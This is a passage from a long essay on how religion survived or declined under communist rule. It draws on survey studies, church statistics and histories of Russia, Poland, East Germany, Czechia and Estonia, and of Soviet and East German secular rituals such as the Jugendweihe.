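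A grandmother can also reach a grandchild whose parents have stopped believing. For example, if her daughter has a 60 per cent chance of keeping the faith and, if she keeps it, a 60 per cent chance of passing it on, 36 per cent of grandchildren would believe without the grandmother's help. If the grandmother also teaches the grandchild and succeeds 40 per cent of the time, whatever the mother believes, the figure rises to 62 per cent.

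Once the ban ends, outside models return and belief can spread much faster. If families pass on their belief only 20 per cent of the time, 20 per cent of their children believe when *q* is zero, but 76 per cent do when *q* is 0.7. Children of unbelievers can also acquire the belief again. This is consistent with the many young Russians who took up religion around 1991, and it suggests that a small believing minority may be enough to restart a religion once its members can teach openly. The decline over the first three generations matters because some believers must remain to do that teaching. Religion recovered much less in East Germany, where many families had stopped passing it on.

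### What people remember about churchgoing

Froese's figures for Russian churchgoing rest on people's memories of childhood. *Looking Backward* (Barro, Dewitte and Iannaccone, 2025) extended the method to 66 countries, using about 200,000 respondents from four waves of the International Social Survey Program between 1991 and 2018.

In their series, 30 per cent of Russian adults attended services at least monthly in 1935 and 4 per cent in 1990. Froese's older series, built on the first wave alone, reached 4 per cent twenty years earlier. The two series may count different frequencies of attendance, but both show a collapse. The decline varied widely across other communist countries. Attendance in Hungary fell from 85 per cent in 1930 to 18 per cent in 1990, while in Poland it fell only from 97 per cent in 1930 to 85 per cent in 2000.

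Barro and colleagues checked the recollections against surveys taken at the time. Across 60 comparisons in 36 countries the correlation was 0.93, although recalled attendance was about four points higher on average. Answers about the same years also hardly changed between waves. Recalled attendance for 1940 to 1985 averaged 52.5 per cent in the 1991 survey and 53.9 per cent in the 2008 survey. These checks suggest that such memories are generally reliable, but there is no good survey from the Soviet period to check Soviet memories against. Soviet parents also had a reason to hide churchgoing from children who might mention it at school, so true attendance may have been somewhat higher than their children recalled.

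The survey asked respondents about their parents' church attendance and their own as children, but not about their grandparents'. A child whose grandmother took her to church every month would still be counted in the figures for children. According to Froese, half of the few Russian parents who attended in 1970 took their children. If that figure comes from comparing the rates for parents and children, only about 2 per cent of Russian children attended regularly that year, whether with their parents or anyone else. Few grandmothers can have been taking children to church regularly, so whatever they passed on, they passed on mostly at home.

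Church attendance did not recover much after communism ended. *Looking Backward* uses an event study to compare countries that left communism with others before and after the change. Relative to the others, attendance in the 16 former communist countries may have risen by a few points in the 1990s, but it often fell back in the 2000s. Barro and his co-authors had expected a revival, and he told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that they were "pretty surprised" by the result.

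Children's attendance recovered more than adults' did, as one would expect if parents had kept their children away from church to protect them and stopped once it was safe. Parents' own attendance may have recovered less because few of them had gone to church as children.

### Values in the families of China's former elite

Families can pass on more than religion. In *Persistence Through Revolutions* (2020), Alberto Alesina and co-authors studied the descendants of China's pre-revolutionary elite. The Communists took land from landlords and rich peasants in the early 1950s, and the Cultural Revolution later disrupted education. The elite's children largely lost their advantage, but the grandchildren regained part of it, earning more and staying in school longer than others their age.

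The grandchildren were also more individualistic, more favourable to markets, less troubled by inequality and more likely to see hard work as the way to succeed. The study links this inheritance to living with grandparents, the last members of the family to have grown up before the revolution.

This supports the idea that a household can pass on values despite a hostile state, but it is limited evidence about religion. Three-generation households may differ from others in ways unrelated to teaching, and kinship networks could explain much of the higher income. China's market reforms also began to reward hard work and schooling just as the grandchildren grew up, while families that had kept their religion got no comparable reward for it.

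### Customs without doctrine

Families pass on some parts of a religion much more easily than others. Suppose they hand on the Easter cake 80 per cent of the time and an explanation of Easter 40 per cent of the time. After three generations, 51 per cent would still bake the cake, but only 6 per cent could explain Easter.

Froese lists what Soviet believers lost when they could no longer worship together: knowledge of doctrine, familiarity with church ritual, and one another's company. A grandmother could teach a prayer and the sign of the cross, but she could not celebrate the liturgy, which in Orthodoxy requires an ordained priest. Few households had a Bible. The priestless Old Believers were better prepared because their ancestors had lost their clergy centuries before and learned to let lay people baptise and hear confessions.

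In the villages of central Russia, the state's campaigns separated feast days from the holy places they had honoured. People kept celebrating the dates after local memory of the places had faded, and the feasts became secular holidays that a grandchild could grow up with while knowing almost nothing about the saints.

People who had passed on a religion at home could also lose their role when it recovered. In parts of the Caucasus, clergy returned to sacred sites after communism and reasserted the control of official institutions, often marginalizing the women who had performed rituals there.

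## National identity, and why atheism lasted in East Germany, Czechia and Estonia

Russian grandmothers could keep prayer going at home but had no way to keep a parish open. In Poland, most parishes stayed open throughout communist rule, and in the early 1980s more than half of the country's Catholics attended church on an ordinary Sunday. In East Germany, most people had left the church by then or had never joined it, although both governments depended on Moscow, taught Marxism in schools and held back the careers of open believers.

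The usual explanation is national identity. Many Poles saw the Catholic Church as the institution that had held the nation together under foreign rule, while East Germans, Czechs and Estonians had little reason to see their churches that way. This explains Poland well, but the other three countries less well.

### Why a national church is hard to suppress

A church that stands for a nation attracts people who would not come for religion alone. In communist Poland, Mass was one of the few large gatherings the Party did not run, so an engineer who doubted God's existence could still attend as a patriot.

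The second village in the earlier example shows how much such people can matter. Two villagers went to church openly, but no one followed because the next two each needed to see three people attending. Suppose an eleventh villager does not believe in God but dislikes the government, and is willing to attend once two others do. She becomes the third, the next two follow, and soon the whole village attends. Officials would struggle to stop her, because attending was legal and she would look the same as someone who came to pray.

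A church's link to national identity also helps protect its clergy. If a priest stands for the nation, arresting him angers even people who never go to Mass, which makes it riskier for the government.

Leaving a church tied to national identity can look like desertion. In Bisin and Verdier's model, the more parents would mind having an unbelieving child, the harder they try to pass on their faith, and they mind more if they think the child would also be lost to the nation. If national feeling doubles how much they mind, it cancels out the effect of state threats to their jobs that make teaching the faith twice as burdensome.

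This depends on whom people blame. Where they remember the church as a foreign ruler's partner, they can see leaving it as patriotic.

### Poland

By 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided all of Poland among themselves, and it regained independence only in 1918. Poles in all three empires still shared the Catholic Church. Russia was Orthodox and Prussia mainly Protestant, so disputes there over schools or bishops easily became disputes over nationality. Prussia jailed the archbishop of Gniezno and Poznań in 1874. In 1901 teachers in the town of Września beat children who refused to answer in German during religion lessons.

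The Second World War made Poland much more uniformly Catholic. In 1931, about two-thirds of its people were Roman Catholic. German forces murdered most of the country's Jews, and new borders and forced resettlement after the war removed most Germans, Ukrainians and Belarusians. The communists therefore governed a population in which nearly all Poles were Catholic.

Poland's communist government interned Cardinal Stefan Wyszyński, the head of the Polish church, in 1953, but freed him in 1956 when new Party leaders needed his help to calm the country. In 1961 the government removed religious teaching from schools, and priests moved the lessons to parish buildings, so Polish children could still learn religion from adults outside the family. Few Russian children could do so.

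Some measures drew attention to what they were meant to suppress. In 1966, the thousandth anniversary of Poland's conversion to Christianity, a copy of the Black Madonna of Częstochowa, the country's most revered icon, was touring the parishes. Police took it back to its monastery and kept it there. Priests then sent the empty frame from parish to parish, where every congregation could see that the government had taken the copy.

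In 1978 Kraków's archbishop was elected Pope John Paul II, which gave Poles a protector their government had no power over. Strikers at the Gdańsk shipyard hung his portrait on the gates in 1980. In December 1981 the government imposed martial law to crush Solidarity, the trade union that grew out of the strikes, and banned most public gatherings except religious services.

Recorded Mass attendance peaked at 57 per cent the next year, according to Notes from Poland's *Church attendance in Poland stable at 30%* (2025). The church began counting only in 1980, so attendance may have been as high before then. The timing still suggests that some people went partly to show their opposition to the government. When secret police officers murdered Jerzy Popiełuszko, a priest close to Solidarity, in 1984, the state felt obliged to put them on trial.

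### Lithuania, Georgia and Armenia

Lithuania was the only Soviet republic with a Catholic majority, and it came closest to the Polish pattern. From 1972 to 1989, Catholics there published an underground chronicle of arrests and church closures, even though the KGB jailed several of its editors. Near the town of Šiauliai, officials repeatedly bulldozed the crosses that covered a hill, and people kept putting up new ones.

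In Georgia and Armenia, national feeling protected the idea of a church better than the institution itself. The Russian Empire had abolished the Georgian Orthodox Church's independence in 1811, so restoring it in 1917 was a national cause as well as a religious one. Soviet closures nevertheless left Georgia with only a few dozen working churches. The head of the Armenian Church died in 1938, almost certainly killed by the secret police. After the war Moscow gave that church more freedom, partly because it wanted influence among Armenians abroad, so Soviet foreign policy protected the church as well as Armenian patriotism did. There are no reliable attendance figures for any of the three republics, so it is difficult to say how much of their religious life depended on national feeling.

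### Czechs, Estonians and other people's churches

A church council burned the Czech preacher Jan Hus as a heretic in 1415. Two centuries later the Habsburg emperor defeated the Protestant nobles of Bohemia outside Prague and made Catholicism compulsory. Nineteenth-century Czech nationalists treated Hus as a hero and the defeat as a national tragedy, and so cast the Catholic Church as an accomplice of foreign rule. When the Habsburg empire collapsed in 1918, a crowd in Prague pulled down a column topped by a statue of the Virgin Mary. In the next few years, a generation before the communists took power in 1948, more than a million Czechs left the Catholic Church, many of them for a new national church that honoured Hus.

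The Slovaks, who lived in the same communist state as the Czechs, are the best evidence that communism alone did not make the Czechs secular. Plough's essay *Why We're Still Atheists* (2024) cites an international study of belief in God in which 40 per cent of Czechs did not believe, compared with 15 per cent of Hungarians, 12 per cent of Slovaks and 3 per cent of Poles. But Slovakia was also more rural than the Czech lands and had been under Hungarian rather than Austrian administration.

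The Czech grievance against Catholicism was that the Habsburgs had imposed it by force. Rule by a foreign Catholic power was not enough to discredit the religion, since Austria also governed southern Poland, which remained devout.

Pew Research Center found that the share of Czechs calling themselves Catholic fell after communism ended, from 44 per cent in 1991 to 21 per cent in its 2015–16 survey. This could have happened without many adults leaving the Church. Suppose that 70 per cent of the oldest third of adults and 31 per cent of the rest were Catholic in 1991. If the oldest third then died, and only 10 per cent of the young adults who replaced them were Catholic, the national share would fall to 24 per cent.

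German-speaking crusaders brought Christianity to Estonia by conquest in the thirteenth century, and their descendants owned most of the land for the next six hundred years. After the Reformation these landlords were Lutheran and had a large say in choosing the pastors. In the 1840s tens of thousands of peasants joined the Russian Orthodox Church, many of them hoping that the tsar would give them land. Estonian nationalism later centred on language and choral song festivals more than on the church, although Jakob Hurt, one of its leaders, was a Lutheran pastor.

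This history cannot fully explain why so many Estonians have no religion, because Latvians had German landlords and Lutheran pastors too. Christianity Today's *Pew* (2017), a summary of the same survey, puts Lutherans at 20 per cent of Estonians and 19 per cent of Latvians, but 45 per cent of Estonians had no religion, compared with 21 per cent of Latvians. Latvia's Catholic region in the east may explain part of the difference. Soviet youth ceremonies that replaced Lutheran confirmation may also have mattered.

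### Protestants in East Germany

East Germans also lived under a government that a foreign army had installed, but their Protestant churches did not become a national refuge, for several reasons. German princes had headed the Protestant churches in their own territories until 1918, which tied the churches to the state. Many Protestants then supported or tolerated the Nazis, and the nation's recent past became a source of shame. East Germans who wanted to live in a different Germany could also move to the West, at least until the Berlin Wall went up in 1961.

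The government did not try to abolish the churches outright. It demolished around sixty churches over four decades, according to the *Plough* essay. In 1952 and 1953 schools expelled about three hundred members of a Protestant youth group, but the government retreated from its harsher measures after a popular uprising in June 1953. It then concentrated on children. Church leaders increasingly sought an accommodation, and in the 1970s a leading bishop said they wanted to be a church within socialism. A settlement in 1978 gave the churches more protection from interference, while the state kept control of education.

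### The secular transition

Religion also declined in democracies, so judging the effect of communist rule in these countries requires some idea of what would have happened without it. In 2009 the sociologist David Voas argued that once a country enters the secular transition, each generation is less religious than the last. In his account, every Western and Central European country follows the same course at about the same speed, over roughly two centuries, and they differ only in when they start.

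Voas divided people into the religious, the secular and a group between them with what he called "fuzzy fidelity". The fuzzy keep some attachment to religion, though it plays little part in their lives. Families rarely go from devout to secular in one generation, so the fuzzy group grows at first and shrinks later. In mathematical form, with *t* as the year of birth counted from the start of a country's transition:

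- religious share = 1/(1 + exp(*b*(*t* − *t*₁)))
- secular share = 1/(1 + exp(−*b*(*t* − *t*₂)))
- fuzzy share = whatever remains

Here *b* sets the speed, *t*₁ is the birth year at which the religious fall to half, and *t*₂ is the birth year at which the secular reach half. The table uses illustrative values of 0.04 for *b*, 70 for *t*₁ and 130 for *t*₂.

| Birth year from start | Religious | Fuzzy | Secular |
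|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 5% | 1% |
| 50 | 69% | 27% | 4% |
| 100 | 23% | 54% | 23% |
| 150 | 4% | 27% | 69% |
| 200 | 1% | 5% | 94% |

In Voas's model, individuals keep the outlook they grew up with, and society changes as younger generations replace older ones. Voas acknowledged that the speed of change varies somewhat and that religion may level off before it disappears. If the rest of the model is right, persecution should make almost no difference to the curve of religious decline.

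### Testing the model in divided Germany

*Can the State Accelerate the Secular Transition?* (Stolz, Pollack and De Graaf, 2020) compares East and West Germany, which were one country until 1945 and then had opposite policies on religion for forty years. West Germany let the churches levy a tax and teach religion in state schools. East Germany pushed religious lessons out of schools and threatened the careers and education of believers and their children.

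The first step was to fit the model to American survey data and to the 2002 European Social Survey, which included 1,821 West Germans and 1,089 East Germans. Respondents counted as religious if they scored at least 7 out of 11 for religiosity and either scored at least 7 for the importance of religion in their lives or attended services monthly. They counted as secular if they scored 3 or less on both scales and prayed and attended services only on special holy days, if at all. Everyone else was classed as fuzzy.

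A statistical model then estimated how much religiosity fell with each birth year and how much each country differed from the common pattern. Dividing a country's difference by the yearly fall gives its lead or lag in years. For example, a difference of 0.8 and a yearly fall of 0.04 would put a country 20 years ahead or behind.

The model classified 91 per cent of West Germans correctly. When East Germany was assumed to be at the same stage as the West, the model classified only 68 per cent of East Germans correctly, by far the worst result for any country. Every generation was more secular than the model predicted, including people who had grown up before the communists came to power, which means that many people must have become more secular as adults.

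Church records count against one possible defence of Voas, that religious decline started earlier in East Germany, because they rule out the two centuries of gradual decline it implies. When Stolz and his co-authors gave East Germany its own starting date, the share classified correctly rose to 93 per cent, better than in the West. They rejected this version because of the records and because the curves had the wrong shape. The records are the stronger argument, since the improved fit shows that it is hard to distinguish an early start from a sudden shock using a survey from a single year.

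People left the churches at almost identical rates in both parts of Germany from 1900 to 1945, but the rates then diverged sharply. Baptisms in the East fell from 85.8 per cent of births in 1950 to 28.3 per cent in 1970, while they declined slowly in the West. Around 80 per cent of East German teenagers had a Protestant confirmation in the early 1950s, but only 33 per cent did in 1958, when the state pressed families to choose its secular ceremony, the Jugendweihe, instead. The declines in the East were too fast to be explained by younger generations replacing older ones.

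The final step was to examine how the state's pressure could still affect people after 1990. The analysis used three surveys of Protestants and people with no religion, conducted for the Protestant Church in 1992, 2002 and 2012, and left out anyone who had moved between East and West.

| | East Germany | West Germany |
|---|---|---|
| No religion in 1950, whole population | 7.6% | 3.7% |
| No religion in 1990, whole population | 69.3% | 11–12% |
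| Had left the church, 1992–2012 surveys | 26.7% | 17.3% |
| Had never had a religion, 1992–2012 surveys | 47.6% | 6.1% |
| Attended at least monthly, 1992–2012 surveys | 7.8% | 22.1% |

On a five-point scale of church attendance, West Germans scored 0.84 higher than East Germans. The difference shrank to 0.07 after adjusting for whether a person had a religion, which therefore accounted for more than 90 per cent of the gap. The result for belief in God was nearly the same. The attendance result is unsurprising, because people without a religion seldom go to church anywhere. It also doesn't prove that the state caused the gap, and the church records are stronger evidence for that claim.

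The surveys also show that being raised without a religion mattered more than leaving one. East Germans were about 51 percentage points more likely than West Germans to have no religion, and people who had never had one accounted for roughly 41 of those points. In 1992, 32 per cent of East Germans born between 1941 and 1950 said they had never had a religion, compared with 77 per cent of those born in the 1960s. Adults who left the churches in the 1950s thus weakened religion mainly by not baptising their children or teaching them the faith.

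### Was the East already different?

The regions that became East and West Germany already differed before they received different governments, although the argument above treats them as similar. *The Separation and Reunification of Germany* (Becker, Mergele and Woessmann, 2020) shows that the border of 1945 followed the old boundaries of provinces and states, so it divided regions with distinct histories. The paper compares 202 eastern counties with 652 western ones. In 1925, the population was 91 per cent Protestant in the East and 49 per cent in the West. In December 1924, left-wing parties won 40.6 per cent of the vote in the East and 25.4 per cent in the West.

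Eastern Protestants were also less observant. Between 1900 and 1910, western churches recorded 55 communions a year per hundred Protestants, and eastern churches about 39. The gap existed even between neighboring counties on either side of the later border. The historian Lucian Hölscher suggested that in large parts of the East, weak church life came before socialism and prepared the way for it.

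About a fifth of East Germany's population left before the Wall closed the border in 1961. Those who left were better educated on average than West Germans and probably less sympathetic to communism.

Becker and colleagues did not recalculate the religious gap. They still conclude that communism had lasting effects, so the question is how much of the religious difference it caused. Stolz and colleagues had anticipated parts of the objection. Their surveys cover only Protestants and people without a religion, so the West's large Catholic population does not inflate the gap.

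They also calculated the largest direct effect that emigration could have had. If all 3.4 million people who left had been religious, their departure from a population of about 18 million, 7.6 per cent of whom had no religion, would have raised that share to a little over 9 per cent. The actual share rose by 17.6 points between 1949 and 1961. But the calculation leaves out the emigrants' influence on other people. If they included the most stubborn believers, whose example would have encouraged others to resist, their departure could have weakened religion more than the calculation shows.

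The earlier gap in practice is harder to dismiss. Before 1914 eastern Protestants took communion about 70 per cent as often as western ones. If the same ratio had applied to churchgoing in the later surveys, around 16 per cent of East Germans would have attended at least monthly instead of 8 per cent, and the gap with the West would have been about 6 points instead of 14. Nearly half of the gap may therefore predate the communist state. This estimate is rough because communion and monthly attendance are different measures.

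Before 1945 eastern and western Germans left their churches at the same rate, and until 1950 more than 80 per cent of babies in both regions were baptised. A long-standing difference in piety cannot explain why confirmations in the East collapsed within a few years in the 1950s. The case that the state caused the mass departures and the end of religious upbringing therefore remains strong. It is much less certain that the same policies would have worked on a more devout population, and Poland's experience suggests that they would not have.

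### Why religion did not return

Most East Germans did not return to church after 1990, though many outsiders had expected them to. Baptisms rose slightly and then fell back. The number of people leaving the church peaked just after the communist state collapsed, when members began to owe church tax. By 2022 fewer than 15 per cent of people in the former East were Protestant and about 5 per cent Catholic, according to the *Plough* essay.

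In Bisin and Verdier's model, a religious minority can keep shrinking without any pressure from the state. About 29 per cent of East Germans were church members in 1990. If believing parents passed on their outlook directly 60 per cent of the time and unbelieving parents 80 per cent of the time, the share of believers would fall by another 4 percentage points in a generation. These rates are invented, but unbelief was easy for East German parents to pass on. The *Plough* writer, born in 1985, recalls that she "had grown up in a world that made sense without God". On a student exchange to Israel, she could not explain to her hosts what being a Christian meant.

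The churches had sheltered the peace and environmental movements in the 1980s, and opponents of the regime filled them in 1989, but this did not bring people back to religion. The protesters needed somewhere to meet, and unlike many Poles, most of them did not see the church as part of who they were.

Stolz and colleagues offer four tentative reasons why East Germany differed from countries such as Poland:

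- Protestants practise less than Catholics on average and identify less strongly with their church.
- East Germany's repression was more consistent and avoided creating martyrs.
- The Nazi past kept the churches from joining religion to national pride.
- The Nazis had already weakened the churches.

Froese and Pfaff have also used competition among churches to explain why atheism lasted in East Germany. With so few countries to compare, nobody can tell how much each of these factors contributed. Czechia was mainly Catholic and still became one of Europe's most secular countries, which weakens explanations that emphasize Protestantism.

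### The limits of the Polish shield

Mass attendance in Poland has fallen since the church lost the communist state as an enemy. In 2025, 30.2 per cent of Catholics expected at Mass attended on the Sunday of the count, a little over half the share in 1982. The share was 36.9 per cent in 2019 and fell to 28.3 per cent during the pandemic in 2021. It has risen slightly since, but the director of the church's statistics institute told reporters that the latest rise does not yet reverse the long decline, according to The Pillar's *Church weddings fall below half of all marriages in Poland*.

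The count is unusually thorough. Wiara.pl's *Kościół w Polsce się zmienia. Niepokojące dane i znaki nadziei* reports that parishes returned nearly 94 per cent of the forms in the latest round. In 2022 the count found 29.5 per cent at Mass, but almost 42 per cent of adults told the polling institute CBOS (2022) that they attended weekly. Some of the difference arises because the count and the survey cover different groups, but some people probably exaggerate, which would mean that churchgoing is still respected.

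The change is largest among young Poles. *A jeśli nie religia, to co jest ważne?* (Bożewicz 2025) reports that the share of Poles aged 18 to 24 who never attend services rose from 16 per cent in 2017 to 31 per cent in 2020 and then stayed about level. Weekly attendance in this group rose slightly in the first half of 2025, though that figure is based on only 558 people.

Weddings show the same trend among younger adults, since Poles now marry at about 30. Church weddings fell from 71.1 per cent of all marriages in 2015 to 47.2 per cent in 2025, according to Interia's *Pierwsza taka sytuacja w historii pomiarów. Zwrot w nowych danych Kościoła*. The number of men training as diocesan priests has fallen by more than half since 2018, which will leave the church with fewer people to pass on the faith.

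Poles who were 24 or younger in 2017 had never lived under communism. They knew the church as an established power with lessons in state schools and influence over politicians. In CBOS's *Religiosity of Poles in recent decades* (2024), critics of the church mention its involvement in politics and its hypocrisy. A church that gains support by standing for the nation against an unpopular government can lose it when people associate the church with politicians they dislike.

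In Poland, settled communities may have protected religious practice as much as patriotism did. In the diocese of Tarnów, in the south-east, 62 per cent attend Mass, compared with 18 per cent in the archdiocese of Szczecin-Kamień on the German border. Tarnów was under Catholic Austria during the partitions, so resistance to a ruler of another religion cannot explain its high attendance. Szczecin was German until 1945, and the Poles who moved in afterwards had left their old parishes behind.

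Poland may have begun Voas's transition late, in which case national feeling delayed the decline without preventing it. Under his model, the fuzzy middle should grow in the early stages, but CBOS (2024) reports that lukewarm believers are becoming fewer while unbelievers increase and the share of the deeply religious stays fairly steady. This casts doubt on a late start but does not refute it, because CBOS and Voas define these groups differently.

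Religious affiliation in Poland has barely changed. Almost 89 per cent of adults still call themselves Roman Catholic, and infant baptisms equalled 87 per cent of births in 2025.

The link between religion and nation is stronger in Orthodox countries than in Catholic ones, but churchgoing is weaker. In Pew's survey, a median of 70 per cent of people in Orthodox-majority countries said that belonging to the church was important to truly sharing the national identity, compared with 57 per cent in Catholic-majority countries. A median of only 10 per cent of Orthodox Christians attended church weekly, and the rate in every Orthodox population surveyed, including Georgia's, was less than half of Poland's 45 per cent.

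Few people in Russia or East Germany attend services weekly. The figure was 7 per cent for Russians in Pew's survey, as reported by Christianity Today, and about 4 per cent for East Germans in the Protestant Church's surveys, which left out Catholics. Yet most Russians call themselves Orthodox, while about three-quarters of those East Germans said they had no religion.

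## Soviet and East German substitute rituals

East German parents who stopped having their children confirmed turned to the state's coming-of-age ceremony, the Jugendweihe. By 1960 nearly nine in ten fourteen-year-olds took part, and families in eastern Germany still hold it. Soviet officials took much longer to offer substitute ceremonies because they had expected ritual to disappear along with religion.

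### Why atheists began designing ceremonies

Victoria Smolkin-Rothrock's doctoral thesis, *A Sacred Space Is Never Empty* (2010), describes the early Bolsheviks' disagreements about ritual. Some wanted no ceremonies at all, not even military oaths. Others would tolerate socialist ones until workers outgrew them, and a third group thought ritual was not inherently religious and could be used to educate people. In 1923, Leon Trotsky welcomed the end of church ceremony but warned that families would still want to mark marriages, births and deaths, and that the church's rituals depended on this need.

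Soviet activists tried "octoberings" in place of baptisms, along with red weddings and red funerals. The satirists Ilf and Petrov described a committee chairman who gives a baby a red satin blanket, then reads a two-hour report on the international situation over the crib. According to Binns's *Soviet Secular Ritual*, Stalin's rise ended the experiment, partly because Trotsky had supported it. For the next thirty years most couples simply signed a register. Khrushchev's daughter married this way in 1949, with one of her father's security men present.

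In January 1956 the head of the Writers' Union passed on a letter from an elderly woman in Saratov who wanted writers to create Soviet rituals. Party officials replied that manufacturing rituals was "not advisable", but eight years later the Central Committee ordered the creation of Soviet rituals throughout the country.

Lost working days were one reason for the change. The six-day week, which the government dropped in 1940, had not stopped people from celebrating feast days. One collective farm of fifteen villages lost 36,400 working days a year to 79 religious holidays. Agitators sometimes persuaded villagers to give up a feast, but the celebrations often resumed after the agitators left.

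Officials therefore began to offer holidays of their own. In May 1964 about 15,000 people in the Donetsk region of Ukraine celebrated Irrigation Day. Local people dressed as mermaids, and a water spirit arrived by boat at a new reservoir.

The churches were also growing again. In Estonia, Lutheran confirmations rose from 3,500 in 1950 to more than 10,000 in 1957. In Leningrad, by contrast, the Communist youth league was more worried about drinking, delinquency and divorce than about religion, and proposed a grand venue for weddings. Binns thinks such social problems mattered more than religion once the policy reached Russia.

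### Weddings, babies and funerals

The first Palace of Weddings opened in a former stately home in Leningrad in November 1959. Couples wore formal clothes, exchanged rings to music and listened to an official in ceremonial dress. Afterwards many had their photographs taken at the city's monuments. In Ukraine the groom also lit a torch from a flame brought from the local war cemetery. Binns visited wedding palaces in Kiev and found the ceremonies sincere and effective, although some couples thought the war theme was overdone.

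By 1977 about three-quarters of Ukrainian marriages took place in wedding palaces or other specially prepared rooms. That figure overstates how far they displaced religious weddings, because couples had to register their marriages anyway and officials were turning the registry offices into ritual halls. Only about 3 per cent of Soviet marriages took place in church in 1961, so for most couples the palace replaced a dingy registry office rather than a church.

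The Soviet naming ceremony competed with christening. Parents brought "honorary parents" in place of godparents, and the baby received a medal and a letter to open when grown up. Only 52 per cent of Ukrainian babies went through the ceremony in 1977, though officials considered this a triumph. Some parents skipped it because they could register a baby without bringing it, because they feared infection, or because the grandmothers who looked after the children often wanted a christening.

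Religious funerals were the hardest rites to replace. Across the Soviet Union, the share of deaths marked by a religious funeral fell from 60 per cent in 1961 to about 32 per cent in 1972, but few people chose the new secular rite. In the Krasnoyarsk region of Siberia, baptisms fell from 9,098 in 1958 to 3,887 in 1964, while church burials rose from 3,899 to 6,564 between 1961 and 1964.

### The tree, the war dead and Lenin

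The New Year's tree was the simplest replacement. Soviet officials had rejected the fir tree because of its link with Christmas. In the 1930s the party leader Pavel Postyshev argued for it, and the state brought it back as part of a secular New Year, with parties for children. By 1957 a Ukrainian farm leader was telling a writer for *Izvestiia*, the government newspaper, that harvest festivals deserved the same treatment.

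Victory Day, which marks the defeat of Nazi Germany, had an advantage because most families had lost someone in the war. Binns wrote in the early 1980s that the sacrifice of the war dead was one of the few effective spiritual symbols in Soviet ritual and far outshone the symbols of the revolution.

The cult of Lenin copied religion more directly. Froese describes how Soviet officials dug up saints to prove that the bodies had decayed, then put Lenin's embalmed body on display. The Yugoslav politician Milovan Djilas visited the tomb in the 1940s and saw women in shawls crossing themselves as they went in.

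### Confirmation in Estonia

Estonian atheists copied Lutheran confirmation closely. Confirmation candidates usually lived at the pastor's house for about three weeks of instruction. From 1957 the state offered a summer camp instead, the Summer Days of Youth, with excursions, theatre and lessons in morals and citizenship. The camp ended with a ceremony at which the young people wore black suits and white dresses, as they would in church.

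| Year | Church confirmations | Summer Days participants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 10,000 | 36 | about 10,000 |
| 1958 | 8,100 | 2,200 | 10,300 |
| 1959 | 6,400 | 6,300 | 12,700 |
| 1960 | 3,950 | 6,950 | 10,900 |
| 1961 | 2,730 | 7,000 | 9,730 |
| 1965 | 550 | 5,000–6,000 | about 6,000 |
| 1970 | 488 | – | – |
| 1976 | 566 | about 10,000 | about 10,600 |

Froese reprints most of these figures. The 1965 camp figure comes from Salo's *Anti-Religious Rites in Estonia*, which also gives 39 participants for 1957. The 1976 figures come from Binns.

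Between 1957 and 1961 confirmations fell by 7,270 and camp attendance rose by 6,964, almost one for one, as we should expect if the camps were replacing confirmation. Confirmations fell by another 2,180 between 1961 and 1965, but the camps were no longer growing, so something else must explain the later fall.

Official pressure is an obvious possible explanation for the decline in church rites. Salo writes that a teacher who married in church could expect immediate dismissal. Khrushchev's campaign against religion also covered these years, and from 1962 parishes had to record the names, addresses and passport details of people who took part in rites. The fall in baptisms in Krasnoyarsk suggests how much such measures could reduce participation, though church closures also contributed there. Confirmations in Estonia had already fallen by nearly three-quarters before the recording rule, so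 the camps probably had an effect of their own.

The official figures probably exaggerate the collapse in confirmations. Estonia's Lutheran archbishop said on Danish radio in 1969 that about 2,000 young people were confirmed each year, while a Soviet article put that year's total at 455. Some families had their children confirmed secretly in other parishes. The archbishop may have wanted his church to look livelier than it was, but even his number is 80 per cent below the 1957 figure. Because 1957 was a peak, the decline is smaller when measured from 1950.

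According to official figures, the share of babies christened fell from 55.8 to 11.8 per cent between 1957 and 1969, while the share of funerals that were religious fell only from 65.5 to 45.7 per cent. Salo, a priest, estimated that about half of Estonians were still Christians in 1969. If he was roughly right, many people had given up the church's ceremonies but kept their faith.

### The Jugendweihe

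The Jugendweihe was a century older than East Germany, the state that made it famous. *Struktur und Geschichte der Jugendweihen/Jugendfeiern* (Meier 2001) traces the word to 1852, when a congregation that had broken with the Protestant church printed a song for the ceremony. The song used the tune of a hymn to Jesus but addressed "fair virtue". The ceremony copied confirmation, and freethinkers and socialists later took it up. The Nazis had their own version, which included an oath to Hitler.

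East Germany's ruling party revived the Jugendweihe in November 1954 and claimed that parents had asked for it. *Die Jugendweihe als staatlicher Erfahrungsraum* (Droit 2014) traces its later development through local party and school reports from East Berlin and interviews with participants. Nationally, participation rose from 17.7 per cent in 1955 to 44.1 per cent in 1958 and 80.4 per cent in 1959, and reached 90 per cent in 1970.

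The party made schools responsible for participation in the Jugendweihe. Teachers promoted the ceremony in class, and those whose pupils stayed away could be accused of too little commitment. The Protestant church in Berlin and Brandenburg at first refused to confirm any child who took part. Pastors held confirmations on the same days as the Jugendweihe and threatened parents with exclusion from the church. In 1957 a party official estimated that participation at one school would have been 68 per cent instead of 35 without the pastors' opposition.

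The church's rule against having both ceremonies hurt the church once the state was winning, because every child who chose the Jugendweihe could not be confirmed. Church leaders eventually allowed young people to have both. The building of the Wall in 1961 also affected families' decisions, since they could no longer expect to leave. At one East Berlin school, participation in the Jugendweihe among doctors' children rose from 33 per cent in 1960 to 93 per cent in 1962.

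Teenagers attended ten to fifteen hours of preparatory classes for the Jugendweihe, which officials criticized for "formalism and routine". Attendance dropped when the classes dwelt on politics. By the 1970s and 1980s, Droit argues, the ceremony had become a popular tradition that had lost most of its ideology. People who went through it generally remember it fondly.

Private associations took over the Jugendweihe from the state in 1990, and participation became voluntary. Cimino (2006), in *Eastern Germany's declining secular rituals*, saw signs that it might be weakening, but Weyel (2009), in *Die Jugendweihe*, still described it as popular in the east. The total number of participants is hard to establish because organizers publish their own figures. The Humanist Association, one of the smaller organizers, had about 10,300 participants across Germany in 2025, according to diesseits' *A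 Successful End to the 2025 Season* (2025). The largest, Jugendweihe Deutschland (2026), was still reporting on ceremonies in its summer magazine, including one for 18 teenagers at a castle near Chemnitz.

### Why some rites lasted

People have suggested several reasons why a substitute rite might outlive its regime. The table gives rough judgements of how the main rites rate against five of them.

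| Rite | Family occasion | Gifts or a day off | Little doctrine | Weak religious rival | Older roots | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Year's tree | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | survives |
| Wedding ceremony | yes | yes | mostly | yes | partly | survives |
| Victory Day | partly | yes | no | yes | no | survives |
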